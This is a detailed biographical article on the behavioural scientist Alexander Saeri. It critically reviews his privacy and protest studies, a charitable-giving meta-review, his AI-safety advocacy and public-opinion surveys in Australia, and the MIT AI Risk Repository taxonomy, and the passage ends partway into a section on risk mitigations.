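# Alexander Saeri, behavioural scientist and AI risk researcher

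## Social psychology, applied behaviour science and Ready Research, 2010 to 2022

Alexander Saeri is an Australian behavioural scientist who works on the risks of artificial intelligence. He is project director of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, according to its *Team* page, and holds posts at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. FutureTech is a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies the technical and economic factors driving progress in computing. The Initiative provides data and frameworks to help decision-makers identify and manage risks from AI, according to its *About Us* page. Saeri came to this work from social psychology, and his early papers are not about AI.

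### Privacy, protest and belonging

Saeri trained at the University of Queensland in Brisbane. The earliest item on the university's list of his work is a 2010 honours thesis (honours is the research year that can follow an Australian bachelor's degree) about why Facebook users do or do not protect their privacy. The journal version, *Predicting Facebook Users' Online Privacy Protection* (Saeri, Ogilvie, La Macchia and colleagues, 2014), started from the theory of planned behaviour, a standard model in psychology. In this theory, people do what they intend to do, and their intentions depend on their attitude to the action, pressure from people who matter to them, and how much control they think they have.

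Saeri and his colleagues distinguished between two kinds of social pressure: injunctive norms, which are what other people approve of, and descriptive norms, which are what they actually do. The two may well differ for online privacy, since nearly everybody approves of protecting it but many people never get round to doing so. The researchers also measured trust in other Facebook users. They measured perceived risk indirectly, by asking students to fill in the missing letter in fragments such as "sc_re". Students who wrote "scare" more often than "score" counted as more alert to risk.

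They recruited 119 first-year psychology students and kept 111 for analysis. Two weeks after the questionnaire, a researcher looked up the public profiles of those who had agreed to it and counted how many of 22 kinds of personal information were visible. Both norms predicted the students' intentions to protect their privacy, with standardised coefficients of .29 and .27 (zero would mean no relation). Perceived risk was a weaker predictor, and attitudes, perceived control and trust did not predict intentions. The full model accounted for 36% of the variation in intentions. However, intentions did not predict how much information the profiles showed. Gender was the only variable in the model that did, with women disclosing less than men.

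The authors suspected that habit was the reason, since people may choose their Facebook settings once and never go back to them, and so be unlikely to change them in a particular fortnight. The null result is fairly weak evidence. Although 107 students gave consent, the degrees of freedom in the behaviour analysis imply that it included only 78 of them, too few to detect a small effect. A decade later, two of the original authors, Winnifred Louis and Joanne Smith, worked on a follow-up with a larger sample of 376 users. In *Predicting Online Privacy Protection for Facebook Users*, Biber, Louis and Smith (2024) set out to replicate and extend the original study, whose result they described as partial support for the extended theory.

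Louis also worked with Saeri on his doctorate, as did the social psychologist Aarti Iyer. The Mavor Lab, a social psychology group at the University of St Andrews, mentions both in a note about a visit he made in his final year. His 2015 thesis is titled *Collective action by outsiders to group conflict and inequality*. Collective action is what members of a group do to improve conditions for the group as a whole, such as marching or striking. Psychologists had a good account of why people inside a conflict take part: they identify with their side, are angry at an injustice, and think their side can win. An outsider, such as an American reading about protests in Athens, begins with none of this. Saeri wanted to know where an outsider's sympathies come from.

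He proposed that people bring them along as general beliefs about how groups ought to relate to each other. Psychologists measure two such sets of beliefs with standard questionnaires. Social dominance orientation is a person's acceptance of a hierarchy in which some groups have more than others. Right-wing authoritarianism is the belief that people should obey authority and keep to traditional norms, together with hostility towards those who refuse. The two often go together, but according to one influential theory, authoritarianism grows out of a sense that the world is dangerous, and social dominance orientation out of a sense that it is a competition which the worthy win.

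In *Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation Predict Outsiders' Responses*, Saeri, Iyer and Louis (2015) tested the proposal in two studies of US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first study, 162 people read about two real conflicts between a government and protesting citizens, one over austerity in Greece and one over a disputed election in Russia. They rated how much they identified with each side, how angry it made them, whether it could achieve its goals and how willing they were to act to support it. The researchers then fitted path models, sets of regressions estimated together, in which ideology could affect willingness to act only through identification, anger and belief that a side could achieve its goals.

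The results for the governments supported the proposal well. People higher on either orientation identified more with the government and felt angrier at the protesters, and both responses were associated with greater willingness to support the government. The model accounted for 53% of the variation in that willingness. The results for the protesters supported the proposal only in part. People high in social dominance orientation identified less with the protesters and felt less anger at the government, as expected, but authoritarianism was linked to neither response, and people high in it actually rated the protesters' chances as better. Belief that a side could win only weakly predicted willingness to act for it, which surprised the researchers because it is usually a stronger predictor among people inside a conflict.

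Participants in the first study had answered all the questions in one sitting. For the second, the researchers measured ideology first and two days later sent participants a story about Silaria, an invented country whose citizens were protesting over unsafe work and unequal pay. They could match both sets of answers for 154 people. This time both orientations predicted identification and anger in the expected direction for both sides. The models accounted for 71% of the variation in willingness to support the government and 33% for the citizens. Adding direct paths from ideology to action did not improve the fit, as expected if ideology works through identification and anger.

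Saeri and his co-authors write that ideology "shapes" outsiders' responses, but the design can't establish this. The two-day gap shows which answers came first, but some third factor could still explain both. Three quarters of the people in the second study called themselves liberal on social issues, and hardly anyone wanted to help the Silarian government, so the 71% depends on a small number of unusual respondents (although rerunning the model on transformed scores gave the same pattern). The study also measured stated willingness to act, which had not predicted what people went on to do in Saeri's Facebook study. With those reservations, the paper's practical advice is plausible: a movement that wants outside allies should stress the beliefs it shares with them, as the Occupy movement did with its slogan about the 99 percent.

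After the doctorate he turned to public health. In 2018 he and four co-authors, among them the psychologist Tegan Cruwys, published an analysis of the New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study, a large national survey that returns to the same people each year. Mental health practitioners had tended to assume that distress makes people withdraw from others. The team tested that direction against its opposite in more than 21,000 adults, using a cross-lagged panel model. Such a model predicts each person's mental health from their social connectedness a year earlier, and connectedness from earlier mental health, while holding constant where the person started on both. Each predicted the other, but the effect of connectedness on mental health was about three times the stronger, as the team put it in The Conversation's *Are you part of a social group?*

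This evidence is also observational, and an event such as losing a job could damage friendships and mental health at different speeds. Hedrih (2026), in *Psychological distress isolates men more than women, according to a 14-year study*, describes a later analysis of the same survey that found the two-way link again over a longer period. Support from others predicted less distress, and distress predicted less support, with the second link stronger in men.

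### BehaviourWorks Australia

In 2018 Saeri joined BehaviourWorks Australia, a group at Monash University in Melbourne that does behaviour science research and consulting for government departments, companies and non-profits. Behaviour science uses psychology and other social sciences to find out why people act as they do and to change specific actions. A behaviour scientist would want to replace an aim like "more awareness of climate change" with a particular action by particular people. Saeri's own formula for this is "WHO needs to do WHAT differently", as given in *Alexander Saeri* (2023), a profile from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, where he was later a visiting researcher.

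Much of the work was for government. For 18 months during the COVID-19 pandemic, he worked with the state government of Victoria on a survey of what people were doing about the virus and why. He also worked on identifying and ranking the behaviours that matter for reaching net zero emissions.

Saeri also worked on scaling up interventions that had succeeded in a trial. An intervention that changes behaviour in a pilot may do nothing when someone else delivers it to a different population. Saeri and his colleagues studied the factors that help or hinder scaling up and used the results to build a free toolkit for practitioners.

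With Stefan Kaufman and others, he also co-authored a 2021 review of the role of behaviour in research on sustainability transitions. In these transitions, whole systems, such as energy supply or transport, shift over a long period to less harmful ways of working. The subject is fairly different from nudges and questionnaires, since laws, markets and technologies all change at once. Saeri later looked to the same literature for lessons about AI.

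### The founding of Ready Research

Outside his job, Saeri founded Ready Research in 2019 with Peter Slattery and Michael Noetel. Slattery was also a researcher at BehaviourWorks. Noetel, a psychologist now at the University of Queensland, has produced systematic reviews and meta-analyses for over a decade, according to the university's page *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*. The three still work together, now on the MIT team.

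The group began as volunteers under the name Rapid Effective Action Development Initiative, or READI. They took their topics from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Its usual causes include global poverty, the treatment of animals and threats to humanity's survival. Behaviour science could help the movement find out what would lead people to do what its members think they should, such as give more to effective charities or eat less meat.

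An entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, first described the group as volunteers and later as a provider of research, training and communication services. The group also gained an academic arm at the University of Queensland, under Noetel and separate from the consulting team. Ready Research says this arm aims to help people make important decisions, reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) and improve global health. By the end of 2022, the posts listed in the EA Forum's *Ready Research* included a review of what influences how much meat and dairy people consume, a plan for an online course on doing good, Slattery's series on building the AI safety movement, and an essay by Saeri that applied behaviour science to AI governance.

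### What makes people give to charity

The group's first project was a review of ways to increase charitable donations. The final version is *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2022). Noetel was not among its 17 authors, who included staff of Giving What We Can, Rethink Priorities and The Life You Can Save, three organisations with ties to effective altruism. The work had no outside funding.

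The paper is a meta-review, which collects systematic reviews rather than individual studies. In a systematic review, researchers use a repeatable search method to collect all the studies of a question. They often add a meta-analysis, which averages the studies' results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. A meta-review suited this subject because research on giving is scattered across economics, marketing and psychology, and there is too much of it for one team to read study by study.

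Saeri and his co-authors registered their plan in advance and searched four databases, first in July 2019 and again in March 2021. Two people independently screened each of 2,294 titles and abstracts. The team then read 60 papers in full and included 21 reviews, which covered 1,339 primary studies and more than two million participants. Fifteen of the 21 contained meta-analyses of donations. The team converted those results to a common scale, the correlation coefficient *r*, and averaged them in what they called a meta-meta-analysis, which allows for variation within and between reviews.

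The average effect of a fundraising technique was *r* = 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.12. If half of all the people approached gave, an effect of this size would mean that about 54% gave when the charity used the technique and 46% when it did not. The average effect is well below those that other researchers have calculated for marketing (0.24) and social psychology (0.21), though some techniques did much better than others.

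| Technique | Effect on giving (*r*) | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing someone else give | 0.22 | Similar in person and through media |
| Being observed by real people | 0.15 | Larger when observation is more intense |
| Showing one identifiable victim | 0.13 | Little use when the need is plainly severe and widespread |
| Promising to match the donation | 0.08 | Interval includes zero; results from laboratory games |
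| Saying "even a penny will help" | 0.03 | More people give, but they give less; interval includes zero |
| Displaying pictures of watching eyes | 0.01 | Effect on the size of donations; interval includes zero |

The largest effect size in the paper, 0.49 for the total amount raised, came from a technique called pique, in which the fundraiser asks for an odd sum, such as 17 cents, so that people stop to wonder why. But the largest request in any of those experiments was three dollars, and Saeri and colleagues doubted that asking for $1,017 instead of $1,000 would have the same effect. Tax relief looked more useful to a real charity. One review, mostly of American data, estimated that each dollar of tax deduction produced an extra $1.44 in donations. The team could not convert this figure to *r*, so they left it out of the average.

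The slower work improved the group's conclusion about one fundraising technique. READI's *What works to promote charitable donations?*, a 2020 summary based on 14 reviews, listed "even a penny will help" among the techniques that the evidence supported. A reader asked how the phrase affected total donations. The answer, from one of the underlying reviews, was that average takings were about 49 with the phrase and 46 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 2022 paper lists the technique under a heading that describes its total benefit as negligible.

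Saeri and his co-authors describe several techniques as robust, but they also rate their certainty about every effect as low. These judgements are hard to reconcile, and the low rating is the safer guide for charities. Many of the underlying experiments were laboratory games with less than ten dollars at stake. Many of the reviews did not check the quality of the studies they included, or ignored publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. Slattery (2022), in *Research Summary*, his short version for the EA Forum, wrote that none of the included reviews had followed best-practice recommendations. A team reviewing other reviews can report such faults but can't correct them without going back to the 1,339 studies.

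Saeri pointed to another limit in a comment on someone else's later review of the same subject. He noted that his paper "necessarily" did not aggregate individual studies, and that it was interesting to see effects that no review had yet covered. The paper gives examples of what this approach misses, such as making donation the default so that people must opt out, and telling donors how much it costs a charity to save a life. Both are directly relevant to the kind of giving that effective altruists want to encourage.

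One of the review's main recommendations was that charities should focus on individual victims. *Victim Identifiability, Number of Victims, and Unit Asking in Charitable Giving* (2024) reports five more recent studies in which an identifiable victim reliably stirred people's feelings but did not reliably raise their donations. Donations did rise with "unit asking", a technique not included in the 2022 review, in which the fundraiser first asks what a person would give to help one child and then what they would give for the whole group.

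## The move to AI governance and the surveys of Australians, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, while still at BehaviourWorks, Saeri was teaching himself about AI governance (the rules, institutions and decisions that shape how people develop and use AI). He told *The EA Behavioral Science Newsletter* (2022) that he wanted to learn from research on earlier technological transitions and on how governments make policy under uncertainty. The same issue, dated 7 December, listed his essay *Concrete actions to improve AI governance* among recent posts on the EA Forum. He had adapted it from a talk he gave that July at an effective altruism conference in Australia.

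### Who needs to do what

Saeri argues that a policy has no effect until somebody acts on it. A law about AI makes AI safer only if companies comply, which depends on what particular employees do. Likewise, a fellowship meant to bring talented people into AI policy works only if they apply and then take policy jobs. In his consulting work he had found that most organisations educated, paid or punished people as they always had, without finding out what influenced the behaviour they wanted to change. Afterwards they often said it was obvious why the effort had failed. So he recommended starting with his usual question about who needs to do what differently.

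He took his worked example from a 2021 paper in *Science* by Shahar Avin and colleagues, who recommended that AI developers keep records of their work for outside auditors to check. These might cover where the training data came from or whom a product could harm. Saeri imagined a respected non-profit with little money that wanted more firms to keep such records. It first chose an audience, machine-learning teams at mid-size AI firms, and a behaviour, documenting how they build their models. It chose this behaviour because it expected records to make AI safer and thought it could influence whether teams kept them.

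Next it interviews or observes the teams to find out what helps and what gets in the way. Saeri sorted the influences into awareness and ability, social and physical context, and motivation, and made up plausible findings for each. The teams know about audit trails in other industries but have never used them in machine learning. Their models use customers' data, so detailed records might breach privacy rules, and they release products so fast that they can hardly keep up with their internal paperwork. Some like the idea because a reputation for responsibility would help them recruit. Others think small firms already face too much regulation.

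The non-profit then looks for an intervention that fits both these findings and its own powers. Saeri listed nine types, from training to fines, which a non-profit can't impose. It could help develop documentation software, but that may achieve little in firms that have no documentation habits. A prize would be easy to offer to many firms, though it might not influence those that don't win. Case studies of firms that kept records without breaking privacy law would at least address one obstacle the teams had raised. The last step is to pilot the intervention before a regulator or an industry body takes it further.

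Saeri invented the example's findings, so it shows how the method would work but isn't evidence that it does. The example also assumes that records make AI safer. He conceded in a footnote that the non-profit may not know which kinds of documentation reduce risk, and behavioural research alone can't determine this. A campaign could persuade every firm to keep records that are useless to auditors. Record-keeping is also no longer rare, at least by organisations' own account. In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025), 49% of the Australian organisations surveyed reported comprehensive records of their AI development, while only 25% had clearly assigned responsibility for AI to anyone.

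A more serious difficulty comes from another of Saeri's footnotes. He chose mid-size firms so that there would be at least tens or hundreds of them, because behaviour science works best at scale. It looks for influences that many people share, and a trial needs enough participants to compare those who received the intervention with those who did not. But only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI systems, too few for a trial to reveal much. A few executives at these companies make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, while watching what their rivals do.

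Saeri answered that other methods suit small numbers of actors better, and referred readers to his 2021 review of sustainability transitions. He adapted four "behavioural lenses" from that review on a poster for an AI event at Monash. One lens is about who wins and who loses from a change, and his example was a "race to the bottom" among companies and states. That describes the problem at the frontier better than a lack of training or awareness does. However, the essay has no worked example of this kind, so the method looks most useful for the many people around the leading developers, such as their staff, business customers, regulators and people considering a career in AI safety.

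### Advocacy in Australia

Saeri spent May and June 2023 at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER, his interests there included how to communicate about catastrophic risks and influence decisions about them. By July he was helping with a campaign to do both in Australia, where the government was asking for public comments on the discussion paper "Safe and Responsible AI".

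Good Ancestors Policy, an advocacy organisation focused on the long term, coordinated submissions. *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023) lists Saeri and Greg Sadler as its two contacts. As part of the campaign, signatories to an open letter asked Ed Husic, the minister responsible, to recognise catastrophic and existential risks from AI, address them alongside better-known risks, work with other countries on governance, and support safety research. Sadler complained in Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI* that Husic was dismissing such risks as "darkly negative".

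The organisers also held workshops to help people write submissions. About 70% of those who gave feedback said they would have been unlikely to make one otherwise. Saeri later said the community had made more than 70 submissions. Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) report in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* that the government received more than 500 in all, so the campaign may have produced about one in seven. They present the 500 submissions as a sign of rising concern and don't mention that one of the three had helped to organise some of the submissions.

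Saeri also helped to run an "unconference" in Melbourne in September 2023, a meeting where participants propose and vote on the sessions. *What we learned from running an Australian AI Safety Unconference* describes him as manager and approver under Jo Small, who was in charge. The event drew 41 people and cost about 1,850 Australian dollars. The most popular session was a debate on whether to halt AI development. Others covered whether Australia and New Zealand mattered for AI safety at all and how to talk about risk "without sounding crazy". Men outnumbered women by about eight to one, and some participants wanted more structure. Saeri's forum profile also lists *AI Safety Unconference, Melbourne 2025* (2025), which announces a later event for about 50 people. It names Michael Kerrison as the contact and doesn't give Saeri a role.

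In November 2023 Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments at a summit in Britain acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Saeri wrote on the EA Forum that he was relieved, because until recently people in Australian policy had dismissed or mocked the idea. At a public meeting that August, he recalled, a senior adviser had compared regulating advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a colony on Mars. Another prominent speaker had compared AI to a kitchen knife, which people can use for good or harm. Saeri said he would "like to think" that the Australian campaign had influenced the decision to sign. It may have, but Australia's closest allies also signed, and a government with no strong view of its own could have signed for that reason alone.

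He also once posted a five-step list on the forum for achieving good AI governance, which he called "pretty easy". When a reader asked if he was serious, he replied that the list was "cheeky or sarcastic" and that he had written it for colleagues who were new to AI safety and wanted to know what success would look like. The first step was to answer questions in moral philosophy that have been open for more than 2,000 years, such as what is good. The second was to build the answers into software that doesn't behave the same way every time. The third was international agreement on regulation that checks this without sacrificing privacy, democracy or free expression, and the fourth was institutions able to cope with whatever powerful AI does to society. The fifth was to finish within about 5 to 20 years, before the technology outpaces people's ability to influence it.

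The joke suggests that he thinks the problem is much harder than his essay might imply. Behaviour science could help with the third and fourth steps, which depend on what officials and companies do, but it has little to offer on the first two.

By November 2025, when the government announced an AI safety institute, Saeri was arguing that such a body needed enough money to attract skilled staff and buy computing power, and that it should concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems that could cause severe or catastrophic harm. In a survey of experts reported by Cyber Daily, 58.2% wanted a wider remit covering both catastrophic risks and issues such as privacy and bias, while 30.6% wanted the institute to focus on catastrophic risks.

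### The 2024 survey

Saeri's claim that the public wanted more than the government was offering came from the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, or SARA. Ready Research and the University of Queensland designed it, with a grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. Between 18 January and 5 February 2024 they surveyed 1,141 adults from an online panel, with quotas for gender, age group and state. They then used multilevel regression with poststratification, which estimates how each type of person (such as Victorian women under 30 with a degree) would answer, and weights the estimates by the number of such people in the census. This corrects for a sample with too many graduates, but not for a panel whose members differ from other Australians in ways the census doesn't measure.

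The researchers asked participants how concerned they were about 14 possible harms. Participants were most concerned about AI acting in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values. Lost jobs, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons and failures of critical infrastructure also ranked high, while surveillance and biased decisions ranked lowest. About four in ten participants supported the development of AI and three in ten opposed it. But Noetel and colleagues report that two-thirds would support a six-month pause, and that 86% wanted a new government body for AI like the one that regulates medicines.

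The 80% in their headline agreed that AI risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The question followed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, about the risk of human extinction. In their article the researchers describe the question as being about "catastrophic risks", a broader and milder idea. Participants could agree without giving anything up, so it's hard to know how much the 80% would sacrifice for this priority. Another question asked people to choose their top three priorities for the government. "Preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" came first, although "dangerous" could cover a faulty medical device as well as a catastrophe.

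Campaigners used the results. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* cites the support for a regulator and for Australian leadership on AI governance. Saeri had campaigned on the same subject six months before the survey, and the fund that paid for the survey belongs to a movement concerned about catastrophic AI risk. These connections don't make the numbers wrong, but they are a reason to look closely at the survey's wording and compare its results with other polls.

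### The 2025 survey and the "4,000 times" gap

The second SARA had 933 participants, and the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to 26 November 2025. Saeri's part in the survey is uncertain. Noetel is the only author of the university's main article, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), which doesn't mention Saeri. Academic Jobs' *UQ Reveals Australia's AI Safety Gap is 4000 Times Bigger Than Thought* names him as a leader of the project, but it is poor evidence for who did what because it also dates the surveys back to 2020, four years before the first one.

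In 2025 the researchers asked about trade-offs. After the first survey, a reader on the EA Forum had worried that it led people to express more concern than they felt, and a member of the team replied that they didn't know if clearer trade-offs would have changed the answers. In the 2025 survey, 80% of participants said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half said they would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. People still favoured caution when it meant giving up possible benefits, although the trade-offs were hypothetical and the researchers supplied the size of the risk.

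Noetel's headline comes from another question, in which 94% said AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He compares this standard with expert forecasts and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier, as if five Dreamliners crashed every day. He appears to be comparing deaths per year. Five crashes a day, with about 330 people on each plane, would kill roughly 600,000 people a year, 4,000 times the 150 or so who die in commercial aviation.

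Noetel doesn't explain in the article how he got from the forecasts to 600,000 deaths a year. The lowest forecast he cites is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. At 600,000 deaths a year, the total over those 75 years would be 45 million. For a 2% chance to produce that expected toll, the catastrophe would have to kill about 2.25 billion people. If it killed a tenth of the world's 8 billion people, the gap would be about 1,400 times, and if it killed everyone, about 14,000 times. The headline therefore depends heavily on an assumed death toll that he doesn't state in the article.

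Noetel also gives the risk of dying on a flight as 1 in 30 million. Comparing that directly with a 2% chance by 2100 isn't sensible, because the first covers a few hours and the second most of a century. Converting both to deaths per year puts them in the same units, but they still rest on very different evidence. Aviation deaths are a count of real accidents, while the AI figure is a judgement about an event that has never happened, spread evenly over the years even though nobody would die from it in most of them. The AI figure also includes systems that don't exist yet, so Noetel is wrong to call it the risk that Australians "currently" face. The participants who asked for aviation standards may also have been picturing a chatbot or a driverless car.

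The basic point holds despite most of this, because the gap would still be about 40-fold even if the forecasts were a hundred times too high. But the 4,000-fold figure is a rough illustration of what some forecasts imply, and the survey did not measure it.

### Does asking about risks create concern?

Some evidence suggests that reading about AI risks makes people more worried about them. For her honours thesis, Tabi Ward led an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, UK and Australia read a short story about a harm from AI, such as a deepfake or a chemical weapon. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, which Saeri's forum profile also lists, reports that every story increased concern, and that stories about one identifiable victim did so slightly more than statistics. Everyone read a story, so some of the increase may have come from answering the same questions twice.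 Still, a survey that presents people with 14 possible harms could well make them more worried too.

A poll of 2,010 Australians in January 2026 allows a more direct check, because it asked about risks both with and without a list. Talbot Mills Research ran it for the Safe AI Campaign, whose report the Minderoo Foundation hosts. According to that report, *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), 10% named loss of control or misaligned AI when asked for the biggest risk in their own words. When given a list of 17 concerns, 68% said they worried about AI "becoming conscious" and escaping human control. For job losses, the figures were 22% without the list and 77% with it. Answers to the two questions aren't strictly comparable, since people can have many worries but only one biggest risk.

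Loss of control ranked second to last of 17 concerns, while 82% were concerned about data privacy and surveillance and 81% about unreliable or biased outputs. SARA's participants had put surveillance and bias at the bottom and unsafe, misaligned AI at the top. Wording probably explains much of this difference. Almost anyone would object to AI that is "not safe" and "not trustworthy", but talk of conscious machines may sound like science fiction. The evidence that Australians fear catastrophic risks more than everyday ones is therefore weaker than the 2024 results suggest.

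Other polls better support the general finding that Australians are wary of AI. Charles Lyons-Jones of the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, reports that 64% thought the risks outweighed the benefits in 2026, up 12 points in two years. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) gives a similar figure from a text-message poll of 3,543 people. The Safe AI Campaign's figure is much lower, but far more of its participants were unsure.

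| Poll | Risks or problems greater | Benefits or solutions greater | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Morgan, October 2025 | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Safe AI Campaign, January 2026 | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| Lowy Institute, 2026 | 64% | 34% | 2% |

Excluding those who were unsure, 58% of the Safe AI Campaign's participants thought the risks were greater, which removes most of the gap. Roy Morgan found that 25% thought AI posed a risk of extinction within 20 years. In the first SARA, about a third said extinction caused by AI was at least moderately likely, but over a 50-year period.

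The number of options similarly affected answers about regulation. The second SARA offered two choices, and 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of innovation. The Safe AI Campaign's pollsters first included a middle option of clear rules that still allow innovation. 53% chose it and 36% chose strict rules. When the pollsters then asked those who had chosen the middle option which way they leaned, the total for strict rules rose to 69%.

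## Cataloguing AI risks and responses at MIT FutureTech, 2024 to 2026

Saeri had joined MIT FutureTech by August 2024, when the group released its database of AI risks. The paper that introduced it, *The AI Risk Repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), lists the same two affiliations for him, Slattery and Emily Grundy, FutureTech and Ready Research, which suggests that he came to MIT as part of an existing team. He now directs the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider project that grew around the database, and keeps his post at Queensland.

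Neil Thompson, who directs FutureTech, is the project's principal investigator. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, Slattery is its engagement lead, and Noetel advises on methods such as systematic reviews. Jess Graham, who also worked on the SARA survey, studies how to classify and address risks. Simon Mylius, an engineer, developed and runs the project's AI incident tracker.

The lines of authority aren't entirely clear from outside, because two adverts for the same job name different managers. In *Senior Researcher MIT AI Risk Initiative*, the new researcher would report to Saeri. In MIT FutureTech's *Senior Researcher*, they would report to Thompson, with Slattery among those giving day-to-day guidance. The job is on site in Massachusetts, but the team slightly prefers people who can work late afternoons and evenings, to overlap with Australia. Saeri's EA Forum profile places him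 in Melbourne, so he seems to direct the project largely from there. Some of the money also goes to Australia, where the University of Queensland lists an MIT grant for 2024 to 2027 and a donation to the Initiative for 2026 to 2028.

### How the team built the Repository

By 2024 many researchers had published lists of AI risks, but the lists didn't match. Two authors might mean different things by "privacy", or one might list "diffusion of responsibility" where another had "noisy training data". The AI Risk Repository is a public database that collects the risks from these lists and classifies them using two systems. Like Saeri's meta-review of charitable giving, it relies on other people's syntheses.

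The researchers registered a plan in April 2024. They searched seven preprint servers and Scopus, a large index of academic publications, for documents that proposed a broad classification of AI risks. They excluded documents that were not in English or that covered a single industry or country. After registering the plan, they also decided to exclude documents that covered only one category of risk.

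The search found 17,288 records. Two people screened them with ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions and shows them the records most likely to be relevant first. The team tested it with four papers they already knew belonged in the review. Three came up, but the fourth was several thousand records further back, which the team attributed to a bug. When they switched to a different model, the fourth paper appeared within the first two records. They stopped screening after 50 records in a row were irrelevant. The second model makes it less likely that they missed much, though this kind of check can only detect missing papers that the reviewers already know about.

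After following up references and asking experts, the team had 43 documents, from which they extracted 777 risks. Experts and members of the public had recommended another 44 documents by March 2025, of which 22 qualified, and a further 78 by December, of which only nine did. These additions brought the total to 74 documents and 1,725 risks in the version published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026.

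Many of the 1,725 database entries describe the same dangers. Unfair discrimination, for example, came up in 63% of the documents in the first version. The documents are also not all independent, since Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind is the first author of three of the 74.

### Two ways to classify a risk

The team sorted the entries by best-fit framework synthesis, a method with roots in health research. Researchers choose the existing classification that best suits their purpose and try to place every item in it. They then look at what doesn't fit, change the categories and try again until nearly everything fits. This is faster than building a scheme from scratch, but the starting classification influences what the researchers notice.

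Some of the published frameworks dealt with how risks arise and others with the harms that result. The team could not merge them into one scheme, so they made two. For causes, they started from a 2016 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which sorted the ways AI might become dangerous by when this happens and whether the danger comes from outside the system or from the system itself. After three rounds of changes, their scheme had three factors: entity, intent and timing.

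The team started its classification of harms from a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and her colleagues, which covered six areas of risk from language models. That taxonomy had no suitable category for failures of AI safety, attacks on AI systems, or races between developers. The revised scheme has seven domains, which the team first divided into 23 subdomains, later adding another for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other.

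Slattery and colleagues explain Yampolskiy's scheme with the example of someone using a language model to write fake news for political gain. This example can also be classified using their own definitions.

| Factor | What coders ask | Fake-news case | All risks, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk? | Human | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Intent | Was the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
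| Timing | Are end users already using the system? | After deployment | Before 13%, after 62%, other 25% |

The subdomain would be "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". A model that gave a false answer to an honest question would go under "false or misleading information", with AI as the entity and the outcome unintentional. When a risk could reasonably go in more than one subdomain, coders choose the most relevant.

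The entity factor is the weakest of the three, because coders followed the wording of each source. If an author wrote that "the model generates" biased text, the risk counted as caused by AI, even if the author ultimately blamed the developers. Slattery and colleagues nevertheless suggest that regulators could use the factor to choose their methods, with training requirements for risks from human decisions and technical standards for risks from AI. A regulator who did this would be choosing methods based on how academic papers were worded. Slattery and colleagues made a better suggestion in the first version of the paper, one that sounds like Saeri's consulting work. They suggested that many risks that authors attribute to AI will shrink only if someone acts differently.

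### What the counts show

The average framework covered eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range of one to 20. More than three quarters discussed AI system safety and failures, but only 7% discussed multi-agent risks and 3% the welfare of AI systems. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported at the launch that most frameworks were missing key risks. That is true when they are compared with the full list of subdomains, but the team made that list by pooling all the frameworks, so almost any single one would look incomplete beside it.

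These figures show what authors wrote about, not how often harms happen. Authors may write more about risks after deployment because more harm occurs then, or because harm to the public is easier to see than a mistake inside a laboratory. Slattery and colleagues think the small share of risks before deployment may deserve attention, but accept that the right balance depends on evidence about frequency and severity, which they did not collect. The sources are mostly academic. The first version contained few documents from the companies that build the most capable systems, with Google DeepMind the main exception.

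The coding has weaknesses too. One person extracted each risk and one person classified it. The team discussed difficult cases, but nobody independently checked most of the decisions. The team also has not tested whether outsiders would put the same risk in the same category, which matters because the scheme is meant to give people a common language. In the classification by harm, 13% of the entries have no category.

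The Repository doesn't measure how likely or severe each risk is, which is its biggest gap for someone deciding what to do first. A company can use the 24 subdomains to check for risks it may have forgotten, but not to set priorities. In his next large study, Saeri therefore asked experts to rank the risks.

The contribution statement in the *Patterns* version of the Repository lists Saeri under every role except supervision: the original idea, methods, data collection, analysis, writing and project administration. Slattery, the first author, shares most of these roles, but not project administration. Such statements don't show how much work each person did, so it would be wrong to call the Repository mainly Saeri's. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the work and had no part in the analysis.

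### Classifying what people propose to do about the risks

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) shifts the focus from AI risks to responses. It defines a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. Saeri is first and corresponding author, so he probably led the work, although the paper has no contribution statement.

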